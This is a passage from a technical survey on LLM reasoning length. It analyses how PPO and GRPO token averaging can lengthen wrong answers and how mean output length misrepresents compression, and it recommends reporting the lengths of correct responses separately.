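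A paper also needs to state whether truncated responses count toward its accuracy and its average lengths. Some contain a correct answer before the cutoff, so they can contribute to C as well as W. On GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens, *The Coupling Tax* (2026) scored 31.8% of truncated responses as correct, compared with 99.0% of finished ones. Leaving responses out can also change accuracy. Qwen3.8-27B's score in *GVS5H* rises from 66.8% to 71.8% if only responses containing code count.

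Kaiser and colleagues' evaluation method requires a truncation flag to distinguish unfinished responses from finished but incorrect ones. Verma recommends reporting the conditions that stop generation and the distribution of lengths, preferably the median and high percentiles. The median is especially useful when a few responses run to a very high limit. In Chen's test of Llama-3.3-70B, six truncated responses out of 15,000 account for 4% of all tokens and raise W by about a tenth, but they barely affect the median.

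## How training can lengthen wrong answers

Developers usually improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning on questions that have checkable answers. The model generates several responses to each question, and responses with right answers get a higher reward. A training algorithm then makes the tokens in high-reward responses more likely and those in low-reward ones less likely.

Responses often grow longer during this training, even when the reward depends only on the answer. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way without first showing it worked examples, and its responses grew steadily longer during training. Many researchers saw this as a sign of better reasoning. Fatemi and colleagues and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) both argue that some of the growth is a side effect of how common algorithms average over tokens, and that this effect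 mainly lengthens wrong answers.

### A fixed penalty spread over more tokens

Fatemi and colleagues analyze PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In their setup, a correct boxed answer gets a reward of 1, an incorrect one −0.5, and a response with no boxed answer −1. The reward arrives only at the last token, so PPO has to distribute it among the earlier tokens.

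To do this, it uses a second network that estimates, at each point in a response, what the final reward will be. Let r be the final reward, V the estimate just before the last token, and R the difference r − V. The last token gets a credit of R, the one before it λR, the one before that λ²R, and so on. The setting λ, typically 0.95, controls how fast the credit fades. In a long response the credits add up to

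R(1 + λ + λ² + …) ≈ R / (1 − λ)

This total is practically the same for 5,000 tokens as for 10,000. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is minus the average credit per token. For a response of T tokens, and leaving out a constant factor, that gives

loss ≈ −R / [T(1 − λ)]

With λ at 0.95, 1/(1 − λ) is 20. If V is zero, the losses are:

| Response | R | Loss at 5,000 tokens | Loss at 10,000 tokens |
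|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Right | 1 | −0.004 | −0.002 |

A lower loss is better, so doubling the length halves both the penalty for a wrong answer and the benefit of a right one. If λ were 1, every token would get full credit and the average would be R at any length, which would remove the dilution. But errors in the estimates would build up over long responses, and Fatemi and colleagues warn that this makes training slow or unstable.

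The formula leaves out changes in the network's estimates during the response. In the worst case these could outweigh the term above, though in practice the rises and falls should mostly cancel out. The argument also depends on the network not predicting failure perfectly. If it estimated −0.5 throughout a hopeless attempt, R would be zero and there would be no penalty to dilute. Fatemi and colleagues argue that another term in the training keeps the estimates between zero and the true reward.

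A lower loss for long failures doesn't by itself make a model write more, because the algorithm adjusts token probabilities and can't set T directly. Training probably lengthens responses by making the token that ends a wrong one less likely. With λ at 0.95, the credit fades to under 1% within 100 tokens of the end, so the penalty for a wrong answer falls mostly on the last few lines, including that final token. The averaging weakens this penalty in longer responses, so training discourages stopping early with a wrong answer more than stopping late with one.

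### Training on problems the model can't solve

Fatemi and colleagues tested the argument by training R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on four olympiad problems that it had failed to solve even with extensive sampling. Every response received a reward of −0.5, and the token limit was 20,000. The loss fell as the responses grew longer.

No response was correct, so the model can't have learned to write more because longer attempts succeeded more often. The close match between length and loss is less informative, because the formula gives longer wrong responses a smaller loss regardless of why they are longer. A second run on the same problems, with a loss that didn't average over length, would have tested the mechanism better.

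When Fatemi and colleagues instead trained the model on problems it could sometimes solve, its responses became shorter and its accuracy rose. This happened with each of their three sets of four AIME problems, which had average success rates of 16%, 25% and 37.5%.

They suggest that this explains why length and accuracy often rise together in large training runs. In their view, repeated failure on hard problems makes the model write more, some of the longer attempts reach a right answer, and training then reinforces those attempts, so the reasoning gains follow from the extra length.

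### The dispute over GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. GRPO compares each response with the others to the same question instead of using a second network. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO then gives every token in a response that response's advantage divided by its length.

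Each token in a wrong 10,000-token response therefore gets half the penalty of a token in a wrong 5,000-token response. Tokens in right responses get a larger boost when the response is shorter. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that GRPO favors shorter right answers and longer wrong ones.

Their fix, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the token limit, instead of by each response's length. It also doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with both algorithms. With GRPO, responses kept growing even after the reward had mostly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong responses on the test benchmarks substantially shorter.

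This is the most direct evidence that the training algorithm can lengthen wrong answers, but the fix also stops dividing by the standard deviation. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that this division lengthens responses too, at least on Countdown, a number puzzle, so some of the improvement may come from removing it.

GRPO divides by response length, so a wrong response of 10,000 tokens gets half the penalty per token of one with 5,000. Fatemi and colleagues object that the longer response also has twice as many tokens, so the total penalty is the same. They are right about the total, but this doesn't justify dividing by length. The standard update for raising the average reward gives every token the full advantage, so the longer response should have a larger total penalty.

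Their own argument is about the token that ends a response. When the advantage is negative, making that token less likely reduces the loss, so training makes the model less likely to stop there. This doesn't depend on dividing by length, so Dr. GRPO wouldn't remove the effect. However, they hold the rest of the response fixed. Training also makes the other tokens in a failed response less likely, including any "Wait" that started another attempt, and that could shorten later responses.

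The two groups agree on the direction of the effect, and despite their dispute, both arguments rely on averaging over response length. PPO's original formula doesn't include this averaging, but Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source versions of PPO and found that all of them do. The PPO argument therefore applies to PPO as programmers commonly write it.

Unsolvable problems affect GRPO differently. If all eight responses to a problem fail, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. When Fatemi and colleagues trained with GRPO on four such problems, responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They attribute this to a separate penalty for drifting from the original model, which is probably smaller for short responses. Under GRPO, any push toward longer wrong answers has to come from questions the model gets right only some of the time.

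### What later experiments found

Several experiments support the idea that wrong responses drive the growth in length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong responses than when it used only right ones. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training questions favor longer responses until the model can solve most of those questions, because it fails them more often.

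How training treats truncated responses also affects length. *VL Norm* (2025) compared versions of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on Countdown. Responses were longest when training ignored truncated attempts, probably because the model then wasn't penalized for running past the limit. They were shortest when training penalized overlong responses.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, doubt that the averaging matters much in GRPO, because right and wrong responses have roughly balanced effects. In the example of eight responses, the two positive advantages add up to 3.46 and the six negative ones to −3.46. This balance could explain a stable mean output length, but if training shortens right answers and lengthens wrong ones, the changes can cancel in M while the gap between C and W widens. The model has no access to the marks when it writes, so training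 would have to affect right and wrong answers differently through cues in the reasoning, such as an answer that has just failed a check.

They also trained the same image-and-text model with GRPO and with GSPO, a related algorithm that also divides by length. Responses grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. They attribute the difference to GSPO discarding more of the updates from wrong responses, so that updates from right ones dominate. But responses grew longer with GSPO too when the researchers added a set of harder mathematics problems to the training data. So dividing by length doesn't always make responses longer overall. These results combine right and wrong responses, so they don't show how W changed.

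Training can make some responses longer even without penalties for wrong answers. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked questions that a model got right every time before training. GRPO gives responses to such questions zero advantage, yet they still grew longer. The same happened when the researchers trained the model to imitate examples, which involves no penalty for failure. Words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on both easy and hard questions, so Wu and colleagues think habits learned on hard questions spread to easy ones.

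Length increased more on the hard questions, which would widen the length gap between wrong and right answers in a pooled benchmark even if training affected both identically.

### How much of the gap training explains

DeepScaleR is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B after further reinforcement learning, so the measurements by Su and colleagues allow a rough before-and-after comparison. On GSM8K, the length gap between wrong and right responses grew from 175 tokens to 1,694. On MATH, the gap barely changed, from 3,614 to 3,646, and wrong responses became slightly shorter. The 8,000-token limit may have hidden some of the change on MATH.

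R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B already had a large gap in length between its wrong and right answers on MATH before that training. DeepSeek trained the R1-Distill models by imitation alone, so the reinforcement learning algorithm's averaging can't have affected them directly. They may have acquired its effects by imitating DeepSeek-R1's text, but models without long reasoning, such as Phi-4, also have a gap of a few hundred tokens. Reinforcement learning is therefore probably one of several causes, and its share likely varies with the algorithm and the training questions.

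### Why many penalties apply only to right answers

Developers can also change response length deliberately by adding a length term to the reward. The simplest version penalizes every token, but Fatemi and colleagues warn that a model may then stop early to reduce the penalty instead of solving the problem.

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, saw a similar failure with a penalty from the Kimi k1.5 project. For each response of length l, this penalty calculates

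s = 0.5 − (l − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

where "shortest" and "longest" are the lengths of the shortest and longest responses to the same question. A right response gets s added to its reward. A wrong one gets s only if it is negative, so it loses reward when its length is above the midpoint. When the researchers used this penalty from the start of training on logic puzzles, responses collapsed to very short ones and accuracy became unstable. The Kimi team itself adds the penalty only at a later stage.

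The danger is clearest when every response to a question is wrong. The responses all get the same reward for correctness, so their total rewards differ only because of length. Training then favors shorter wrong answers on questions where the model may need to explore more. Yuan and colleagues found that applying the length penalty only to right responses avoided the worst of the collapse.

Penalizing wrong responses for length doesn't always do this much damage. A method called ALP penalizes length in both right and wrong responses, though less on questions the model seldom solves. In Nohara and colleagues' experiments, it produced the version of Qwen3-4B-Base that did best on the 2024 AIME. The effect of a penalty probably depends on its strength and timing as well as on which responses it covers.

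Yuan and colleagues' own method, the lazy length penalty, applies only to right responses. It also ignores small differences in length, so in the logic experiments every right response within 200 tokens of the shortest right one got the same bonus of 0.5. If the right responses to a question ranged from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, one of 1,150 would get the full bonus, one of 2,000 would get nothing and one of 3,000 would lose 0.5. The penalty switches off whenever accuracy falls more than five percentage points below its best level so far.

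Dynamic outlier truncation, the method in *Anti-Length Shift*, penalizes unusually long responses without a length term in the reward. When every response to a question is right, it cuts off any that is more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average, and the program regrades the shortened text. If the average is 2,000 tokens and the standard deviation is 400, a response of 3,500 tokens gets cut at 3,200 and will usually lose its final answer. If it is then the only failure in a group of 32, its advantage is −5.6, a very strong penalty. The method affects only about 0.5% of responses. Wu and colleagues also cap training responses at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, which adds pressure to be brief because a response that hasn't reached the right answer by then gets no reward.

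*HAPO* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) compares the length of each response with h, the length of the shortest right response to the same question so far in training. The length reward is a cosine curve that falls from 1 for a very short response to 0 at length h and −1 at 2h. Right responses get this reward, with a floor of −0.7. Wrong responses get it only when it is negative.

When h is 500 tokens, a right response of 167 tokens gets a length reward of 0.87. A wrong response gets zero at 400 tokens and −1 at 1,000. A wrong response that is already shorter than h gains nothing by getting shorter. Huang and colleagues chose this rule because they assumed that a short wrong response may be an attempt at a more concise solution. Questions the model has never solved have no value of h and therefore no length reward, so HAPO puts no direct pressure on the length of wrong responses to them.

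| Method | Right responses | Wrong responses | Acts directly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy length penalty | Smaller bonus, or a penalty, for excess length | No length term | C |
| Dynamic outlier truncation | Cuts off extreme outliers if every response is right | No truncation | C |
| HAPO | Bonus below the record length, penalty above it | Penalty above the record length | C and W |

A method that acts directly on C can also change W, because the same model writes both right and wrong answers. Habits that shorten right answers may carry over to wrong ones, just as habits from hard questions seem to carry over to easy ones.

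Length penalties that cover wrong responses can also narrow the length gap between wrong and right responses to the same question. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, tracked the correlation between length and correctness among responses to the same question while training with two such penalties. The correlation started out negative, meaning shorter responses were more often right, and moved toward zero as responses became shorter. Stronger penalties shortened responses faster but reduced accuracy faster too.

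Wang, Deng and colleagues take a negative correlation between length and correctness as a sign that the model is overthinking and could safely write less. They therefore propose reinforcing the shortest right response to each question instead of penalizing length. But a model that stops once it finds an answer would show the same correlation, so the correlation alone doesn't show how much text can safely be removed.

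## How average length misjudges compression

Papers on compression usually report accuracy and mean output length before and after training. When the mean falls, the correct responses may have become shorter, the wrong ones may have become shorter, or the model may be giving fewer wrong answers, which tend to be long. Usually several of these happen at once, and the mean doesn't show how much each contributed.

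### Splitting the change into three parts

The mean is M = aC + (1 − a)W, where a is the accuracy, C the correct length and W the wrong length. Let Δ stand for a change (after minus before), and let a bar stand for the average of the before and after values, so that ā is halfway between the old accuracy and the new one. The change in any product xy is then exactly x̄Δy + ȳΔx. For the two halves of M, this gives

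Δ(aC) = āΔC + C̄Δa

Δ[(1 − a)W] = (1 − ā)ΔW − W̄Δa

Adding them gives the change in the mean:

ΔM = āΔC + (1 − ā)ΔW − (W̄ − C̄)Δa

The term āΔC is the contribution of shorter correct responses, and (1 − ā)ΔW is the contribution of shorter wrong ones. The last term is the composition effect, the change in the mean that comes only from a change in the share of correct responses. The split is exact because it uses the barred values. Using the "before" values instead would leave a fourth term, Δa(ΔC − ΔW), that doesn't belong to any one cause.

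For example, suppose training raises the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 50%, cuts C from 7,462 tokens to 6,000 and cuts W from 14,269 to 9,000. The starting values are the measured ones and the rest are invented. M falls from 12,227 to 7,500, or by 39%, for these reasons:

| Part | Calculation | Tokens | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter correct responses | 0.4 × (−1,462) | −585 | 12% |
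| Shorter wrong responses | 0.6 × (−5,269) | −3,161 | 67% |
| Composition effect | −4,903.5 × 0.2 | −981 | 21% |

The model's solutions are 20% shorter, but a paper could truthfully report higher accuracy with 39% fewer tokens, and a reader might take 39% to be the reduction in solution length.

### One change at a time

How much each part matters depends on the benchmark. The table below starts from the same model's measured lengths on AIME and MATH500 and changes one thing at a time. A published compression method reached the higher accuracies in the table.

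| Change | Effect on M, AIME 2024 | Effect on M, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses 40% shorter | −33% | −16% |
| Correct responses 40% shorter | −7% | −24% |
| Accuracy up to 52.2% on AIME, 89.9% on MATH500 | −12% | −12% |

If accuracy stays the same, each group's effect on the average length M is its percentage change in length multiplied by its share of the tokens. Wrong responses make up 82% of the tokens on AIME, so cutting them by 40% lowers M by 33%. On MATH500 they make up only 40%, so the same cut lowers M by 16%.

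Making every correct AIME solution 40% shorter would therefore reduce M only slightly. M would fall by 33% if the model just ended its failed attempts sooner, even though every correct solution was as long as before.

The composition effect reverses when right answers are longer than wrong ones, as Son and colleagues found for GPT-5 on KAIO. If GPT-5's accuracy on KAIO rose by ten percentage points while its right and wrong answers kept the same average lengths, its overall average would rise by about 330 tokens, or 4%. Someone looking only at that average would think the model had become wordier.

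C and W can also mislead, because training can change which questions each one averages over. Suppose a model solves 30 questions in 4,000 tokens each. After training, it solves those in 3,000 tokens each and also solves 20 harder ones in 9,000 each. C rises from 4,000 to 5,400, even though the model's solutions to the original 30 are each a quarter shorter. A fall in C is still better evidence of compression than a fall in M, but it isn't conclusive when accuracy has changed a lot.

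### Training on the shorter of two responses

The clearest real case is an experiment by Su and colleagues, who generated two responses to each training question from GSM8K and MATH, then trained the model to prefer the shorter one whether or not it was right. They didn't need the correct answers because their training method, SimPO, uses only pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Average output length fell by about 30% to 60%, while accuracy fluctuated but stayed acceptable. When Su and colleagues tracked right and wrong responses separately, they found that the right ones had become only 10% to 25% shorter. They conclude that most of the reduction came from wrong responses, which were much longer and easier to shorten.

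When one response in a pair is right and the other wrong, the shorter one is more often right. A preference for short responses is therefore also a weak preference for correct ones, which helps explain why accuracy survived training that didn't take correctness into account.

On GSM8K, wrong responses shrank by a much larger percentage than correct ones. On MATH, the two percentages were similar, according to the paper's appendix, so the percentage fall in M is a reasonable estimate of the percentage fall in C if accuracy hasn't changed.

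The MATH result doesn't fit easily with the headline ranges, though. At constant accuracy, the percentage fall in M has to lie between those of C and W, so if both fell by 25% or less, M couldn't have fallen by 30%. Either the ranges are only approximate, or accuracy on MATH rose and the composition effect accounts for the rest of the fall. With the lengths Fatemi and colleagues measured on MATH500, a rise in accuracy of about four percentage points would be enough.

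The test settings may also have exaggerated the drop in the length of wrong answers. Su and colleagues tested with a limit of 32,000 tokens and at temperature zero, a setting at which small distilled models often loop. If training prevented some of those loops, W would drop sharply even if the model reasoned no more concisely.

### What a total can and can't settle

Accuracy and the mean alone don't determine the split, but they still put limits on it.

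Fatemi and colleagues shortened R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's responses by training it further on eight MATH problems. On the 2024 AIME, its mean length fell from 12,104 tokens to 6,752, or by 44%, while accuracy slipped from 32.5% to 30.0%. Lower accuracy normally raises the mean, so the composition effect can't explain the fall. The paper also gives C and W for the original model, so it is possible to work out what W must have become for any given C:

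| Correct length after training | Change in C | Wrong length needed | Change in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,462 | 0% | 6,448 | −55% |
| 5,597 | −25% | 7,247 | −49% |
| 4,121 | −45% | 7,880 | −45% |
| 2,985 | −60% | 8,367 | −41% |

Every row gives the published mean of 6,752. Wrong responses must have become much shorter, but correct ones could have stayed the same length or shrunk by more than half. The first row is unlikely because it would make wrong responses shorter than correct ones. If wrong responses were still at least as long as correct ones, the average length of correct responses (C) was at most 6,752, so it fell by at least 10%.

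On MATH500, the same training cut the mean response length from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, and accuracy afterwards was 81.0%. Even if the wrong responses had shrunk to nothing, C, the mean length of correct responses, could be at most 1,965 / 0.81, or 2,426 tokens, which is 31% below its original 3,518. So we can tell from the overall mean that correct responses became shorter on this easier benchmark, where they account for most of the tokens.

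The paper's headline figure for this model, a reduction of over 54%, obscures the difference. It compares the average of the four benchmarks' mean lengths before and after training. AIME has only 30 of the 3,588 problems but accounts for 44% of the starting average, and most of its tokens are in failed attempts.

### When accuracy rises sharply

The results of dynamic outlier truncation, Wu and colleagues' method, are harder to interpret because accuracy changed so much. On the 2024 AIME, training with an 8,000-token cap raised R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy from 30.0% to 52.2% and cut its mean length by 67%, from 15,498 tokens to 5,151. The 78% reduction in the abstract comes from a version with a 4,000-token cap, which reached 43.1% accuracy.

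The result tables don't give separate lengths for right and wrong responses. The lengths from Fatemi and colleagues can't replace the missing figures, because at 30% accuracy they imply a mean length of 12,227, well below the 15,498 in this evaluation. Two hypothetical scenarios both match the published accuracies and mean lengths. In one, wrong responses are 1.9 times as long as right ones before and after training. In the other, they are three times as long before training and the same length afterward.

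| | Ratio stays at 1.9 | Ratio falls from 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 9,508 to 3,602 (−62%) | 6,458 to 5,151 (−20%) |
| W | 18,065 to 6,843 (−62%) | 19,373 to 5,151 (−73%) |
| Share of the fall from shorter correct responses | 23% | 5% |
| Share from shorter wrong responses | 64% | 81% |
| Share from the composition effect | 13% | 14% |

In both cases, the composition effect accounts for about a seventh of the fall in mean length, so most of the fall comes from responses becoming shorter, not from the gain in accuracy. But the total fall doesn't show whether correct responses became 20% or 62% shorter.

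Even the true value of C might understate the compression, because the trained model now succeeds on many attempts it used to fail, and these probably involve harder problems with longer solutions. Wu and colleagues print some matched examples. On one problem about logarithms, the original model's response used 22,514 tokens, while the trained model reached the right answer in 959. They chose this example to illustrate the method, so it isn't evidence of the average effect.

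They also repeated the training without the truncation step but kept the rest of the recipe, including the cap on training responses. That version scored 51.5% with a mean of 6,879 tokens, so about 83% of the fall from 15,498 happened without the step the method is named after. Adding the step cut the mean by another 25%. Because accuracy was nearly the same, hardly any of that 25% can be a composition effect.

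The paper's results for Qwen3-4B show that the average length of all responses can be quite informative when accuracy is high. On MATH-500, mean length fell from 5,197 tokens to 2,072 under a 16,000-token training cap, while accuracy went from 94.35% to 94.98%. Even if every wrong response originally ran to the evaluation limit of 32,768 tokens, correct ones would have averaged about 3,550. After training, they can't have averaged more than about 2,180, so they became at least 38% shorter on average, whatever happened to the wrong ones.

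### When accuracy hardly changes

When accuracy stays flat, most of the composition effect disappears, but a change in average length can still come from C, W or both. *ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 1.5B model with a reward that depends on the shortest correct response found so far for each question. A correct response gets 1 if it is at most 10% longer than the shortest one and 0.5 otherwise. A wrong response gets 0 at any length.

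On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 28.8% and mean length fell 55%, from 12,019 tokens to 5,350. If the gap in length between wrong and right answers was similar to the one Fatemi and colleagues measured, the larger share of right answers would account for about 60 of the 6,669 tokens saved.

Correct responses can't account for most of the saving, even though the reward favors brevity only in them. About 71% of responses were still wrong after training, so their average length, W, can't have been above 5,350 / 0.712, or roughly 7,500 tokens. Before training, W was at least 12,019 if wrong responses were longer than correct ones, as they usually are for this model. Wrong responses therefore became at least 37% shorter, although the reward didn't depend on their length. Habits the model learned on correct responses apparently carried over to wrong ones.

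The comparison by Chen and colleagues is a smaller example. The two methods had the same accuracy, and their mean lengths differed by 3.13%, or 225 tokens. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −0.535 to 0.539 percentage points. Even a difference at the upper end of that interval, with a gap of 8,000 tokens between wrong and right answers, would change the mean by only about 43 tokens, so the composition effect doesn't explain the difference in length.

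Two methods can have equal accuracy and still solve different questions. Their method got at least one correct response in 16 attempts on 87.67% of questions, compared with 86.08% for the other. It must have been right less often on some other questions, since overall accuracy was the same. Its correct responses therefore cover a somewhat different mix of questions, and C could differ for that reason alone.

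### Results that look inside the total

A few papers report more than mean length. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a penalty on the text after the first correct answer in a correct response. If the first correct answer comes 6,000 tokens into a 10,000-token response, the penalty is 0.4. Wrong responses get no length penalty.

The paper plots the lengths of right and wrong responses separately on three datasets. Wrong responses tended to be longer both before and after training, and both groups got shorter. This is direct evidence that the method shortened correct responses, and another sign that a penalty on correct responses also shortens wrong ones. The plots show the direction of the change more clearly than its size, so readers can't tell from them which group's lengths fell by the larger percentage.

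The same model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 68.5% to 62.4% in the version with the largest average saving, while mean length fell from 17,402 tokens to 11,965. Here the composition effect makes the compression look smaller, because the additional wrong responses tend to be longer and raise the mean. If wrong responses were on average 10,000 tokens longer than right ones, the additional ones would have added about 610 tokens to the mean, and responses would have shrunk somewhat more than the 31% fall suggests.

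There is also some evidence that the model cut repeated checks, since correct answers appeared fewer times within each response after training. On one 2024 AIME problem, the original model reached the answer, 116, and then verified it seven more times. The trained version that shortened its responses the most didn't re-check it at all.

The mean can also understate compression. In *ConPress*, Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026) noticed that models write less about each question when a prompt contains several. They collected correct responses to such prompts and trained models to imitate them on single questions. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 2025 AIME, accuracy barely changed and mean length fell by 18%, from 10,643 tokens to 8,698.

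The number of reasoning tokens before the first correct answer fell by 30%, from 7,791 to 5,480, and total reasoning in the same comparison fell by 29%, from 8,562 to 6,089. The first measure applies only to responses that contain a correct answer, so it probably describes mostly successful responses. If its values are close to the average length of correct responses, the published means imply that the average for wrong responses fell by 14%, from about 11,900 to 10,300. In that case, correct responses shortened by a considerably larger percentage than the mean suggests. The evaluation limit of 16,000 tokens may also have hidden some of the reduction in the longest failures.

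This result contrasts with the one from Su and colleagues. Deng and colleagues trained only on correct responses, which might be why correct responses shrank more. But ExpThink also favored brevity only in correct responses, and wrong ones still became much shorter. The reward or training data alone doesn't reliably predict whether correct or wrong responses will change more.

*Concise-9B* (2026) divides the saving by where it occurs in the reasoning instead of by correctness. It compares a model trained for brevity with the original Qwen3.5-9B on the same problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Average reasoning length fell from 12,643 tokens to 8,229. Of the 4,414 tokens saved, 3,814 (86%) came after the model's answer was settled and 600 came before.

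Because the comparison uses the same problems, a different mix of questions can't have caused the fall. The comparison also supports the claim that training mainly removed reasoning that wasn't changing the answer. But some of those 3,814 tokens may come from failed attempts in which the model had already settled on a wrong answer.

Some methods save tokens mainly by cutting off wrong responses. *Lil* (2026) studies sparse attention, which saves computation by letting a model use only part of its earlier text at each step. This can make the model lose track of its work and continue indefinitely. The paper's early-stopping method, Guardian, saves tokens mostly by ending these wrong responses, though it also stops some correct ones in which the model keeps re-checking its answer.

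An endless response has no final length, so the saving from stopping it depends on the length assumed for it. *Lil* counts such responses as twice the length the model writes with full attention, to avoid overstating the saving.

*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) also plots the lengths of right and wrong responses separately during training. Compared with ordinary PPO, its method shortened responses most on MATH500 and the 2024 AIME, the two hardest of its four benchmarks. A larger reduction on hard benchmarks could come from their many long wrong responses, or from correct responses that are longer and have more to remove, so comparing benchmarks can't replace measuring right and wrong responses separately.

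### Shorter failures are still a saving

One objection is that users pay for wrong responses too. If a model is going to fail, it is better for it to fail in 8,000 tokens than in 14,000. On AIME, wrong responses account for most of the small model's tokens, so shortening them is the quickest way to reduce the bill. Cutting W by 40% would save about 4,000 tokens per response. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, that would save 20 cents per response.

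The reply is right, and Bian and colleagues provide evidence that such savings are useful in practice. They generated up to 512 responses to each problem on the 2024 AIME and submitted the most common answer. Shorter responses allow more attempts for the same number of tokens. With a limit of 200,000 tokens, their compressed model was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the original. This benefit doesn't depend on whether the tokens were saved on right or wrong responses.

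So a fall in M, at the same token limit and with no loss of accuracy, supports the claim that a model has become cheaper to run on that benchmark. It doesn't by itself support claims that the model solves problems more concisely or has stopped re-checking answers it already had. Those claims require evidence that its correct responses have become shorter, preferably on the same questions.

A drop in mean length on a benchmark also doesn't show that users will save the same percentage on their own questions. Suppose training shortens wrong answers by 40% and leaves right answers unchanged, which lowers the mean on AIME by 33%. If the same model gets 95% of a company's questions right, and its right and wrong answers are as long as they are on MATH500, the company would save only about 6%. If training had instead shortened only the right answers by 40%, the company would save about 34%, even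 though the mean on AIME would have fallen by just 7%.

When accuracy and length improve together, presenting the whole fall in M as a second achievement counts part of it twice. That part, the composition effect, does save tokens, but it results from the higher accuracy, which the paper has already reported.

Making failures shorter can also lose correct answers that would appear only at a higher token limit. At the 32,000-token limit, *Concise-9B* solved 930 of the hard problems and the original model solved 934. When both could continue to 80,000 tokens, *Concise-9B* solved 25 fewer than the original (95% interval 1 to 49), because many of the original's long responses that counted as failures at 32,000 tokens went on to reach a correct answer.

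Dividing accuracy by mean length doesn't fix these problems. Bian and colleagues use this ratio to measure efficiency, and in one experiment they gave correct but long responses no reward. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell to 7.9%, with a mean response length of only 1,510 tokens. Averaged over five benchmarks, that version's ratio was 61.4, compared with 23.3 for the version they recommend.

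## Reporting correct answers separately, and counting the cost of failures

The most direct way to find out whether a model's solutions have become shorter is to average the lengths of its correct responses alone. This average, C, doesn't change when the model merely stops sooner on questions it would have gotten wrong anyway. Calculating C requires no extra data, since the evaluator has already graded every response and counted its tokens.

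Some papers already report the length of correct answers separately. Su and colleagues list the average lengths of correct and incorrect responses side by side. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, define a model's efficiency as the average token count of its correct reasoning. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CrossThink*, present the length of correct answers as a main result.

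Akter and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, on different mixtures of questions. One mixture was all mathematics, and another had two parts general questions, on subjects such as law and economics, to one part mathematics. The model trained on the broader mixture used 28% fewer tokens in its correct responses across all the benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, its correct responses averaged 229 tokens, compared with 351 for the model trained only on mathematics.

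Differences in which questions the two models got right can't explain much of the 122-token gap on MMLU. The models' accuracies were 74.9% and 74.2%. Even if a tenth of each model's correct responses were to questions the other got wrong, those responses would have to differ by about 1,200 tokens on average to produce the gap. That is unlikely when a typical response is a few hundred tokens long.

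A right answer can also be a lucky guess. On GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question, both models scored 38.6%. A model that knew the answer to 18% of the questions and guessed at the rest would get about that score. More than half of its right answers would be lucky guesses, so on such a benchmark C is largely the average length of responses that guessed correctly.

### When C moves the wrong way

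Training can change which questions C covers. Take a benchmark of 100 questions, 60 of them easy, with one response to each. A model at first solves only the easy ones, in 2,000 tokens each. Training shortens those solutions to 1,600 tokens and also enables the model to solve 20 hard questions, in 8,000 tokens each. C goes from 2,000 to

(60 × 1,600 + 20 × 8,000) / 80 = 3,200

That is a 60% increase, even though the solution to every question the model could already solve is now a fifth shorter. The shorter solutions to easy questions lower C by 400 tokens, but the newly solved hard questions raise it by 1,600.

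Suppose a model initially solves the 60 easy questions in 2,000 tokens each and the 20 hard ones in 8,000 each, so C is 3,500. Training then makes it fail the hard questions but changes nothing else. C falls by 43%, to 2,000, even though no solution has become shorter.

The loss of hard questions is the more worrying case, because compression often reduces accuracy and the resulting fall in C can be mistaken for shorter reasoning. How much this matters depends on how far accuracy falls. Compression lowered the accuracy of Cheng and colleagues' 7B model on MATH500 by about two percentage points. Even if the lost correct answers had been three times as long as the average correct answer, losing them would have lowered C by only about 5%, compared with the 59% fall in mean length.

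The problem is much bigger when accuracy changes a lot. With the same number of attempts, over 40% of the 1.5B model's correct AIME answers after training with dynamic outlier truncation are additional to the number it got before. C would therefore be measured on quite different sets of correct answers before and after training.

Comparisons between models have the same weakness. On HorizonMath, the benchmark of mostly unsolved mathematics problems, Wang, Motwani and colleagues report that correct answers averaged 16,300 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol Max. These averages cover different sets of problems. Gemini solved three, all among the ten that people had already solved, while GPT-5.6 Sol Max solved seven of those ten and six that had been open. The averages therefore don't show which model writes less on a problem they both solve.

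### Comparing the same questions

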